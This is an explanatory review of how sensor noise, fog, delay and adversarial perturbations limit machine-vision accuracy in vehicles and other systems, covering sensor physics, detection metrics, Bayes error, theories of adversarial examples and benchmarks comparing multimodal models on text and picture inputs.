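# Sensor noise and the accuracy of machine vision in vehicles, aircraft and power grids

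## How sensors and perception software work

Sensor noise is random error in an instrument's measurements. Machine vision software uses these measurements to work out what is around a vehicle or aircraft, and it has to cope with rain, dirt, broken parts and occasional deliberate interference as well as noise. Its perception system turns the measurements, or sensor data, into a list of objects, positions and speeds. In automated cars, the data comes from some mix of cameras, radar and lidar, a scanner that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. On electricity grids, a phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the size, phase and frequency of the voltage or current at one point many times a second, using a clock that all the units share.

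The sensors in a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) on a fast road at dusk might have to detect a person standing beside a broken-down vehicle 60 metres ahead. At that speed, the car would reach the person in two seconds.

### Camera, lidar and radar

Light bounces off the person's coat, passes through the camera's lens and lands on a chip with millions of pixels. The European Machine Vision Association's camera standard (EMVA 2021) models each pixel as collecting photons during the exposure, some of which release electrons. A capacitor converts the electrons' charge to a voltage, an amplifier increases the voltage, and a converter rounds it to a whole number, the grey value. Because photons arrive unevenly, the electron count varies from one exposure to the next even under steady light, typically by the square root of its average. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons is therefore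 off by about 100, or 1%, while a pixel imaging a dark coat at dusk might collect 100 and be off by 10, or 10%. This part of the error comes from the light itself, so it affects every camera, and the electronics add more.

A processor then turns the grey values into a picture for the recognition software. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the processor reconstructs the full colour of every pixel and may then reduce noise or adjust contrast.

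Cameras are cheap and capture the fine detail needed to tell a person from a post. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (Viktor and Kiss, 2026) gives their typical rate as 20 to 60 frames a second. A car travelling at 30 metres a second moves between 0.5 and 1.5 metres between frames at those rates. A single camera does not measure depth directly. A child close by and an adult farther away can fill the same pixels, so software has to infer which one is there.

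Lidar measures distance by sending out a short infrared pulse and timing its echo. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) gives the distance as half the speed of light multiplied by the round-trip time. An echo from 60 metres away takes 0.4 microseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured point by 15 centimetres. Sunlight reflected from the object also reaches the detector, so the electronics need a rule for what counts as an echo. Guo's model uses a threshold five times the typical size of the noise. Noise alone exceeds this threshold fewer than three times in ten million comparisons, but an echo only as strong as the threshold is missed half the time. A lower threshold would catch more weak echoes but also let in more phantom points. The same trade-off applies later, in setting how much evidence the software needs before it reports a pedestrian.

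Lidar beams also spread apart with distance. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares four roadside lidars with between 16 and 128 beams. Neighbouring beams in the 32-beam model are one degree apart, or about a metre at 60 metres, so a standing adult would return one or two rows of points. The two most expensive models have spacings as fine as 0.1 degree, enough for about sixteen rows where the beams are densest. Cui and colleagues required at least 40 points for a usable target. They found that a target with fewer points was generally a sparse moving cluster whose position, extent and orientation they could not determine reliably. Their targets were cars, e-bikes and bicycles. For people on foot, *Walking Further* (2026) reports extreme sparsity and noise beyond about 30 metres, half the 60-metre distance in the scene here. Fog and rain also scatter the pulses.

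Radar sends out radio waves in chirps of steadily rising frequency and uses the echoes to work out how far away an object is, at what angle, and how fast it is approaching or receding. Darkness has almost no effect on it and bad weather affects it only slightly, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). Radar is less good at measuring angle. Conventional car radars do not measure height (*RadarXFormer*, 2026), and the review *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* notes that radar's coarse resolution makes it hard to tell apart individual people in a crowd. Radar also measures only the part of an object's speed that is along the line of sight, which is almost zero for someone walking straight across the car's path. Guardrails and other vehicles can reflect the signal back by a second route, making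 the radar detect objects that are not there, which *DoGFlow* (2025) describes as ghost targets.

Even the strength of a pedestrian's radar echo varies. In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, a study for the American road safety agency NHTSA, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) drove two automotive radars towards standing mannequins over several days. Readings from metal calibration targets stayed consistent, but the mannequins' echoes varied moderately between sessions. The adult mannequin's echo varied most when the mannequin faced towards or away from the sensor. One radar delivered a measurement roughly every 72 milliseconds and the other roughly every 100, in which time the car in the scene travels 2.2 and 3 metres respectively.

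Since the weaknesses differ, many vehicles combine several sensors into one estimate, which engineers call sensor fusion.

### Digitised data and sensor data

A computer stores the output of all three sensors as numbers, just as it stores a letter or a bank record, but the numbers stand for different things.

Digitised data is information that a computer already holds as exact symbols. In a plain text file, the number 107 stands for the letter k, and the software has nothing to estimate. Sensor data consists of estimates, each with an error. A pixel value of 107 stands for an amount of light, but the right value may have been 104 or 111, and another picture a moment later will probably give a different number. A camera file is as digital as a text file, so a computer can copy it just as perfectly, but the copy will contain the same errors.

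A program that opens a record reads exactly what a clerk typed, even if the clerk typed the wrong date of birth. A photograph of a printed page turns text back into sensor data, because the letters become patterns of grey that software first has to recognise as letters.

### From measurement to braking

A perception system starts with detection, which finds an object and draws a box around it. Classification gives the box a label, such as "pedestrian". Tracking links the box with those from earlier frames to work out the object's direction and speed. Prediction estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds, and planning chooses whether to brake, steer or carry on. Some designs merge several of these steps in one neural network, but in the typical arrangement that *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes, the detector gives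 the prediction module a box, a class and the likelihood that an object is present. Any errors in these outputs carry through to the prediction module.

Small errors in position can become large errors in speed. When Cui and colleagues annotated the same car separately in the data from each of their four lidars, the centres of the boxes were a median of 0.18 metres apart, which is good agreement. But suppose a detector places a person standing still by the road 0.18 metres too far left in one scan and 0.18 metres too far right a tenth of a second later. The speed calculated from those two positions is wrong by 3.6 metres a second, so the person appears to be running into the road.

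Tracking software deals with this by smoothing over several measurements, which takes time. At 30 metres a second, every 0.1 second of delay in detection uses up 3 metres, so a system that waits for four more scans at ten a second has used 12 of its 60 metres. Computing also takes time. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives a limit of 90 milliseconds for the control signal of a car in town at 40 km/h. The car travels one metre in that time.

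*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an experiment that added artificial delay to driving models. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the models completed at least 91% of their routes. At 200 milliseconds, they completed at most 8% and collided on at least 83%. Performance dropped sharply at about 150 milliseconds in this experiment, but that threshold will depend on the model, the speed and the road. The result explains why a detector can score better on stored recordings, where processing delay doesn't count, than it would perform on the road. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, built a detector that compensates for its own delay, but on an embedded computer it still reached only about 80% of its offline performance.

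### Four kinds of disturbance

People in the field often use "noise" for anything that spoils a measurement. The causes behave differently enough to need separate names.

Random noise is the variation in a sensor's readings that remains even when everything works properly, such as fluctuations in the number of electrons each camera pixel collects. It changes from frame to frame, and averaging reduces it.

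A corruption is any degradation of the data that is not a deliberate attempt to cause an error. Examples include fog, a dead pixel and a misaligned camera. Averaging frames does little to help, because a corruption such as a dirty lens affects every frame in the same way. Possenti and colleagues, who call all of these "faults", have released a toolkit with 94 routines for adding them to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. They also follow the car industry's safety standard in distinguishing a fault (a dead pixel) from the error it may cause (a wrong value) and the failure that the error may lead to (no braking).

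Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur even when nothing is broken. *MODISSA* (2021), a paper on a research vehicle, reports that the vehicle's lidar software became worse at classifying pedestrians when the sensors were mounted at a different angle from the one used for the training recordings.

An adversarial perturbation is a change, often small, that someone makes to a model's input to cause an error. For example, an attacker might aim an electromagnetic signal at an image sensor to alter the picture it produces.

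### Counting the errors

A miss is a real object that the system does not report, and a false alarm is a reported object that does not exist. Recall is the share of real objects that the system finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. If a test contains 100 pedestrians, and the detector finds 90 of them and reports 10 more that do not exist, recall and precision are both 90%. With 30 false alarms instead of 10, recall would still be 90%, but precision would fall to 75%, because only 90 of the 120 reports would be correct.

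To count detections, testers need a rule for when an object has been found. They usually divide the area shared by the predicted box and the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores 50%. Testers choose the minimum score that counts as found, and the choice affects the results considerably. *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) set a lenient minimum of 10%. Its roadside radar had a precision of 78.3% and a recall of 56.8%, so it still missed more than four in ten vehicles.

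Detectors attach a confidence score to every report, and engineers set a threshold below which the system discards the report. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, much as in the lidar's electronics. The middle row of the table below is the example just given, and all three rows are invented.

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
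| High | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Low | 96 | 4 | 64 | 60% | 96% |

Average precision combines all the thresholds into one score from 0 to 100%. In a crude version with these three rows, precision is 100% for the first 60 pedestrians, 90% for the next 30, 60% for another 6 and zero for the 4 that the detector never finds. The average over all 100 pedestrians is 90.6%. Real benchmarks use a similar calculation with many more thresholds.

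A plain average precision score counts a pedestrian missed at 10 metres the same as one missed at 80. It also does not translate directly into accidents, because a car gets many frames to find the same person. If a detector missed a person in 10% of frames and the frames were independent, it would miss three in a row once in a thousand times. But a person hidden by glare in one frame is very likely hidden in the next, so the real rate can be far higher.

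### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The consequences of a missed detection depend partly on who is supposed to be watching the road. Vehicles' automated features are commonly described using six levels defined by the engineering association SAE International and summarised in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. At Level 1 the system supports the driver with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both together. From Level 3 the system drives, although at Level 3 a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system can drive without a human driver under limited conditions, and a Level 5 system can do so under all conditions.

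The important distinction for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human is driving and must supervise, even "if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering" (SAE International, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation*, 2022). From Level 3 up, the system performs the complete driving task, including avoiding crashes (SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, 2021).

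Which errors a designer can accept depends on whether a human is driving. If an automatic emergency brake misses a person beside a broken-down car, the driver is no worse off than in a car without the system, provided the driver was not relying on it. A false alarm makes the car brake hard on a fast road for no reason, so the makers have reason to set a high threshold for braking. Makers of a Level 4 taxi with nobody at the wheel have less freedom to do this, because no one else will brake if the taxi misses the person.

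## Why noise and small disturbances cause errors in theory

### Light and fog

At dusk, few photons from the person beside the broken-down car reach the camera. If a pixel collects N photons, its random error is about √N. Its signal-to-noise ratio (the size of the measured quantity divided by the typical size of its random error) is therefore also about √N. This ratio is about 10 for 100 photons and 100 for 10,000, and doubling it takes four times as much light.

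*Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) describes this noise as a fundamental limit for ordinary light sources, and *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) gives √N as the best signal-to-noise ratio a noise-free camera could reach. A larger sensor or a longer exposure collects more photons (*Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors*, 2020), but a car at 30 metres a second travels 1.2 metres during a 40-millisecond exposure, which blurs nearby objects at the roadside.

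Fog weakens light exponentially, so every metre removes the same fraction of what is left. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. A visibility of 100 metres therefore corresponds to an extinction coefficient of about 0.03 per metre, or a loss of roughly 3% in each metre. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) apply the same coefficient to camera images and lidar pulses in *FogDrive*, a simulated driving dataset. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so an echo from R metres away keeps a share exp(−2 × 0.03 × R) of its clear-air strength, which is about 5% at 50 metres and 0.25% at 100 metres. With Guo's detection threshold of five times the noise, an echo from 50 metres that was 100 times the noise in clear air would only just reach the threshold in this fog, and the lidar would miss it half the time.

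These percentages are based on the assumptions that infrared laser light and visible light fade alike and that the fog is uniform. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) makes the same assumptions, but real fog varies. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues that visibility alone is not enough to calculate how much light fog scatters back, because droplet size also affects it.

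Fog also scatters light back to the sensor. When this echo is stronger than the weakened echo from an object, the simulator in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) moves the lidar point closer to the sensor, creating a phantom point in mid-air.

In a camera image, the scattered light brightens everything towards the same grey. Suppose a pixel on the person's coat collects 50 photons in clear air and a pixel on the verge behind it collects 100. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, only 17% of this difference, or about 8 photons, remains at 60 metres. If the fog glows as brightly as the verge, each pixel still collects 90 to 100 photons and has a random error of about 10. Software can increase the contrast, but this amplifies the noise equally. Averaging over 100 pixels of coat would cut the error to 1 and make the shape visible again, but it would also blur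 fine detail.

Fog barely affects radar because radar waves, at about 4 millimetres, are much longer than the width of fog droplets, which measure 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres. Panwar and colleagues therefore leave their radar data unaltered.

### The best achievable error

Suppose software has to tell a person from a post using one measurement that averages 0 for posts and 4 for people. Random error spreads the readings around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so some readings could have come from either object. If people and posts are equally common, the best rule is to classify readings above 2 as people and the rest as posts, but this still gets 2.3% of cases wrong.

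For two equal bell curves whose averages are d standard deviations apart, the smallest possible error is Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. If the noise in the example doubles, the averages are only two standard deviations apart, and the smallest possible error rises from 2.3% to 15.9%.

Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. No classifier can do better, because the minimum depends only on how much the classes overlap (*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, 2024). Researchers can rarely calculate it for real pictures, because they would need to know exactly how likely every possible picture is. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) instead uses synthetic versions of standard image collections, for which the minimum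 is known, and reports that some models came very close to it. The theory shows that noise sets a minimum error rate, but that minimum is usually unknown for a given pedestrian detector.

A camera also takes many measurements at once. If each of 100 pixels separates a person from a post by 0.4 standard deviations, and the pixels' errors are independent, together they separate the two by 0.4 × √100, or 4 standard deviations. At twice the distance, the person fills only 25 pixels, so the separation falls to 2 and the lowest possible error rate rises to 15.9%, even though no pixel has become noisier. Combining four independent frames would bring the separation back to 4, but waiting for the three extra frames at 20 frames a second takes 0.15 seconds, in which the car travels 4.5 metres.

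### Why digital data stays exact

The same bell curves apply when a computer reads a bit, because a bit is physically a voltage with some noise. Here, though, engineers choose the two voltages. If each lies six standard deviations from the dividing line, the circuit misreads about one bit in a billion.

Each stage of a digital circuit also restores the bit by reading the incoming voltage as 0 or 1 and sending out a full-strength voltage, so small errors disappear before they add up. Over 100 stages, the chance of an error is only about one in ten million. If each stage instead passed on the voltage with a little more noise, the noise after 100 stages would be ten times as large (√100), the margin would shrink from 6 standard deviations to 0.6, and 27% of bits would come out wrong.

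Noise can cause errors in digital data too. Doubling the noise cuts the margin from six standard deviations to three and raises the error rate from one in a billion to about one in 740. Engineers can respond by moving the voltages further apart or adding check bits. But they can't make a person look less like a post, and a circuit can't restore a noisy pixel value to one of a few permitted values, because pixels aren't limited to a few values.

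### What processing can recover

Software can make a noisy picture look much cleaner, but according to a theorem called the data processing inequality, no calculation on a measurement can increase the information it contains about the scene. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) similarly proves that, when there are two classes, the best possible classifier for processed data makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier for the original data.

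Engineers nevertheless clean up images before classifying them, and Turgeman and Tirer show why this can help. A real classifier has to learn to tell the classes apart from a limited number of examples, and irrelevant variation in the data makes this harder. They study two classes with bell-shaped distributions in many dimensions, and a processing step that discards dimensions but keeps the full difference between the class averages. According to their approximate formula, this step always lowers the classification error when both classes have the same number of training examples.

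The gain can be large. For two classes four standard deviations apart, with 1,000 dimensions and 100 training examples per class, the formula gives an error of about 9%. Cutting the data to 100 dimensions lowers the error to about 3%, close to the minimum possible of 2.3%. The error falls because the same number of examples can train the classifier more accurately when there are fewer dimensions, even though the processing adds no information about any single picture.

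Prior knowledge also helps by supplying information that the measurement lacks. Tracking software with a built-in rule that people cannot jump a third of a metre sideways in a tenth of a second can reject the false running speed calculated in the previous section. But prior knowledge can cause errors when it is wrong. Software trained on data in which people almost never stand on fast roads will need stronger evidence than usual to report someone who does.

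### Random noise and worst-case changes

Photon noise raises or lowers each pixel's value at random. An attacker who knows the model can choose the direction of each change, so far smaller changes are enough to cause an error.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose every weight is either +1 or −1. An attacker who raises each value with a positive weight by one grey level, and lowers each of the others by one, changes the total by 150,528. If the values instead go up or down by one level at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically changes by about 388, the square root of 150,528. Random noise therefore has to be about 388 times as large as the worst-case change to have the same effect, or √n times as large for a picture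 with n values.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this ratio holds, up to constant factors and with high probability, for linear classifiers. They extended it to classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible pictures where the label changes, is nearly flat. In their example, a change too small to see made a neural network label a photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke, while the random noise needed to cause the same mistake was plainly visible.

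They also studied attackers who can only combine a random set of m patterns. Such an attacker needs a change √(n/m) times as large as the worst case. With access to 1% of the dimensions, the change is only ten times as large, which may still be invisible. In tests on 1,000 images for each of four networks, the average result was within about 10% of the formula's prediction for every pattern set they tried, the smallest containing 1% of the dimensions.

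Random noise does less harm when the errors in different pixels cancel out, which requires them to be largely independent. Photon noise is largely independent from pixel to pixel, but fog and glare shift thousands of neighbouring pixels together. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to some correlated noise and to rounding errors.

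The theory has another gap for deep networks. For purely random noise, it requires the boundaries between classes to be extremely flat when a picture has many values. Fawzi and colleagues found the boundaries nearly flat in two-dimensional slices, except at junctions where several classes meet. But they could not measure the curvature in all dimensions, so their evidence that real networks meet the condition is indirect.

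### Two explanations of adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a model's weakness against attackers follows from its mistakes on noisy pictures, even though random noise must be much larger than an attacker's changes to cause errors.

Researchers add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of a picture, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and measure the model's error rate μ on the noisy copies. If the pictures that the model gets wrong all lie beyond a flat boundary, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

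At this noise strength, a typical noisy copy of a picture with 150,528 values is much further away, at a distance of about 39 (0.1 × √150,528). A model that correctly handles 99% of such copies would still get some picture wrong only 0.23 from the original, roughly 170 times closer. Spread evenly over the picture, a disturbance of 0.23 changes each value by about a seventh of one grey level.

Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on several networks trained on two standard collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most test images, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicted, but some images deviated more. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error of a particular kind at a distance of 0.246. They found one at 0.189, but when they searched for any wrong label, they found one at only 0.024.

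Part of the argument holds for an error region of any shape, not only one with a flat boundary. By a theorem about bell-shaped distributions, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies only to the noisy copies, and the clean picture could be further from an error, depending on how the boundary curves.

In at least one clear exception, a network that other researchers had trained to resist small attacks on handwritten digits was less accurate in random noise than an ordinary network (78.2% against 96.9%). Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is far from linear. The link also does not hold for every type of corruption, as training against attacks made their CIFAR-10 network perform worse in simulated fog.

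*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a rival account. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the right label, including faint patterns that people don't notice. Some of these patterns are useful on new pictures, but a tiny change to a picture can reverse them. The paper calls these non-robust features. Formally, a feature is a number calculated from the picture. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change an attacker is allowed to make.

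To test this, they took the training pictures from the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and gave each class the label of another. They then altered each picture slightly so that an existing network would assign it the false label. To a person, every label still looked wrong. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It classified 43.7% of them correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 63.3% when they instead chose the false labels at random, and 95.3% when they trained on the original data. The new network must have learned something from the small alterations that also helps classify ordinary pictures.

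One objection is that the alterations might carry traces of ordinary, robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge another researcher's calculation showing that such leakage could explain a small part of the accuracy with random labels. The objection is weaker for the 43.7% result, because the robust features in that version of the experiment point to the wrong label and should have lowered the score. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite some that do not exploit useful features at all. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) examines whether such features are real properties of the world or artefacts.

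The two accounts are partly compatible. Ford and colleagues relate the distance of the nearest error to a model's performance in noise, while Ilyas and colleagues explain why training would produce a boundary that close. They differ in their implications for a remedy. If the fragile features do predict the label, a model that ignores them loses useful evidence and may become less accurate on clean pictures. If a pedestrian detector relies on such features, ordinary blur or rain could remove some of its evidence without any attacker. Both sets of experiments used collections of photographs, so they do not establish how much this matters on a road.

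### Misses and false alarms

The halfway line in the example of the person and the post gives both mistakes equal weight, but a designer can move it. The table shows what happens when the noise doubles and the two averages stay the same, at 0 when no person is present and 4 when there is one.

| Reading needed to report a person | Misses | False alarms | Misses, noise doubled | False alarms, noise doubled |
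|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 30.9% | 6.7% |

Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms, but more noise increases both at every threshold in the table. To keep false alarms at 0.1% when the noise doubles, a designer has to raise the threshold from 3 to 6, and the system then misses 84% of people instead of 16%. This problem affects automatic emergency brakes, which must almost never brake without cause.

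The threshold with the fewest total errors can be dangerous. Suppose a person is present in one frame in a thousand. With the original noise, total errors are lowest at a threshold of about 3.7, because nearly all frames are empty and a lower threshold would add more false alarms than it would prevent misses. At that setting, the system misses 39% of people. If the designer counts a miss as a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold moves back to 2. Someone has to choose this weighting before the best threshold can be calculated.

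*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) treats the two mistakes separately for this reason, calling a dangerous false alarm a "ghost". Researchers who compare pedestrian detectors often plot the miss rate against false alarms per image. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) averages the miss rate over settings from one false alarm per image down to one per hundred images. For a camera taking 20 frames a second, even the strictest setting would mean a false alarm every five seconds. A vehicle could not brake for each one, so its software has to confirm detections using further frames or another sensor.

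### Errors that occur together

Confirmation across frames helps much more when the errors are independent. The previous section's detector misses a person in 10% of frames. If those misses were independent, it would miss the same person in ten consecutive frames once in ten billion times. If the misses were caused by glare that lasted for all ten frames, it would miss the person in all ten 10% of the time.

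Even a rare cause, if it lasts through a whole approach, can largely determine the chance of missing the person in every frame. Suppose low sun blinds the camera throughout one approach in a hundred, and independent misses bring the overall miss rate to 10% of frames. The chance of missing the person in all ten frames is then about 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if all misses were independent. A test that reports only the 10% average would give the same result in both cases.

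*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for perception software, treats errors in locating an oncoming car as independent of each other if rain or snow causes them, but not if the car's reflective surface does, because the surface stays the same from frame to frame. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), standard tracking software assumes that detections are independent over time, although those close together in time are highly correlated.

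Similarly, if two sensors each miss 1% of people independently, both miss one person in 10,000. If every miss has a shared cause, both miss the same 1%, so the second sensor adds nothing. If a shared cause blinds both sensors 0.5% of the time and each misses about another 0.5% on its own, both fail about 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as independent sensors would.

Independence would also make safety much easier to prove. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that showing directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent systems would need far less testing, because their failure rates multiply. To show with 95% confidence that a single system fails less than once in 100 million trials, a tester needs about 300 million trials without a failure. If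 an accident happens only when two independent systems both fail, each only has to fail less than once in 10,000 trials, and about 37,000 trials without a failure are enough for each.

Gottschalk and colleagues then tested whether neural networks fail independently, using small pictures of objects, handwritten characters and three-dimensional digits. They varied the training data, the design and the starting weights. Even for the most different networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the networks always fail together. If two systems each missed 1% of people and their errors had a correlation of 0.60, both would miss the same person about 0.6% of the time, which is 60 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual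 networks less accurate.

Giving each network a different view of the three-dimensional digits, to represent different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but did not remove it. These were toy tasks, and the correlation in a real car could be higher or lower, depending partly on which sensors the car combines. Fog weakens both a camera's image and a lidar's echoes, so the two are likely to fail together in fog. Radar does not share this weakness, although it has others.

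## Experiments comparing digital data with sensor readings of the same content

If AI is less accurate on sensor data than on digitised data, a model should do worse when it gets the same content from a sensor instead of a file. A gap between the two scores can have three causes. The sensor may lose information, as a camera does when few photons reach it. The model's visual processing may miss details that are in the picture. Or the model may have had too little training on content in that form.

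Most experiments compare text with a picture drawn by software, such as a chess position written in letters and a diagram of the same position. These pictures are still digital data, because no camera was involved and their pixel values are as exact as the letters. If the drawing shows everything in the text, any difference in accuracy comes from the model's visual processing or its training. To measure the effect of a sensor, researchers have to photograph or scan a file and compare the model's accuracy on the copy and the original. Retraining the model on the same kind of picture tests whether its training caused the difference. If the difference disappears, the pictures contained enough information.

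### The same problem as text and as a picture

*IsoBench* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested early multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, on 1,887 problems in mathematics, science, chess and networks of connected points. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used 3,200 multiple-choice questions in four fields that already have both a written and a drawn notation. A model might get a molecule as a string of symbols or a structural diagram, and a tune as typed notes or sheet music.

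In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" in ordinary exam questions with pictures of those things and left the rest of each question as text. All 42 models they tested did worse with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points. In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave six freely downloadable models rows of shapes, either named or drawn. The models had to work out a rule, such as "give the second shape", from up to 16 solved examples. With 16 examples, their average scores over 38 rules were 12 to 29 points lower for the drawings.

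| Study | Problems | Model | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Maths, science, networks, chess | GPT-4 Turbo | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| | | Claude 3 Opus | 72.0% | 43.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | Chess, chemistry, music, networks | GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.1 | 82.7% | 57.8% |
| Hua and colleagues | Exam questions | GPT-5.2 | 97.2% | 88.7% |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 91.4% |
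| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 92.6% |
| Xue and colleagues | Selecting a shape from a row | Gemma 4 31B | 95.1% | 60.1% |

The tests differ too much for the table to show a trend over time. Even the smaller gaps matter. For example, GPT-5.2 got 2.8% of the exam questions wrong when they were given as text and 11.3% wrong when they were given with pictures, about four times as many.

Part of that increase may come from how Hua and colleagues chose their 1,516 questions. They kept only those that another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had answered correctly as text, which probably raises the text scores. Some of the pictures were also ambiguous. Two people choosing each picture's meaning from four options got 92.0% and 89.2% right, and the average question contained more than four pictures.

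The results also differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 scored 80.6% on typed music but only 34.3% on sheet music, where guessing would give 25%. On chess it did slightly better with diagrams (74.6%) than with written positions (71.0%). GPT-4 Turbo judged whether a curve was convex or concave more accurately from a graph (74.8%) than from a formula (65.6%). But when counting the points where a line changed direction, it scored 5.9% from the graph and 96.1% from computer code for the same function.

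Models split text into chunks before processing it, which can also cause problems. Tang and colleagues found that the chunks often cut chemical formulas and chess positions in meaningless places, which may be why models do relatively well with pictures in chess. But when the researchers split the chess positions more sensibly for one model, its accuracy hardly changed (54.0%, compared with 54.2% before), perhaps because it had never trained on text split that way.

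A small gap can also mean that a model does poorly with both names and pictures. When the models in the shape tests had to compare two neighbouring shapes, they did about equally well with names and drawings only because they were close to guessing with both.

### Seeing and working out

A model can fail on a picture because it misreads the picture or because it reasons wrongly about what it has read. Hua and colleagues separated some of the possible causes by replacing words such as "cards" with images of the printed words. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.6% on this version, 0.8 points below its plain-text score. It lost another five points when it had to recognise photograph-like pictures of the objects instead. Seven of the nine models tested showed a similar pattern, but two weaker ones lost nearly everything at the printed-word stage. Adding blank white images to the original text made almost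 no difference, so longer input doesn't explain the gap.

Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked models to list the lines in a drawing of connected points before answering a counting question about it, such as how many routes led from one corner to the other. A wrong answer after a correct list is a counting mistake. Of 144 errors by the main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 115 followed a correct list. The model also failed on the other 29 questions when it was given the drawing as text, so misreading the picture may not have caused those errors either.

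The result changed when the model could write a program to do the counting. With an exact text list of the lines, it solved 57 of 60 problems on large grids of up to 10 by 10 points. Reading the picture then became the weak point, as the model missed 2.8% of horizontal lines and 0.8% of vertical ones in a single reading. A complete 10-by-10 grid has 180 lines, so at those rates one reading would miss about three, and a single missing line can make the count wrong.

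Liu then had the model read each picture twice and check any disagreement on an enlarged detail. When both readings used the upright picture, the model listed every line correctly for 57 of 96 grids. When one reading used a copy rotated by 90 degrees, the number rose to 86. The upright readings shared many mistakes, much as a detector can miss the same person in consecutive frames. The drawings contained no sensor noise, so the missing lines are good evidence of a weakness in visual processing.

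### How much training can recover

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, rendered the text of standard tests as black letters on a white image. GPT-5.2 did almost as well on images as on text for general exam questions (90.9% against 92.3%) and slightly better on images for school mathematics (96.5% against 95.8%). A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 93.6% on the same mathematics as text but 30.7% as images.

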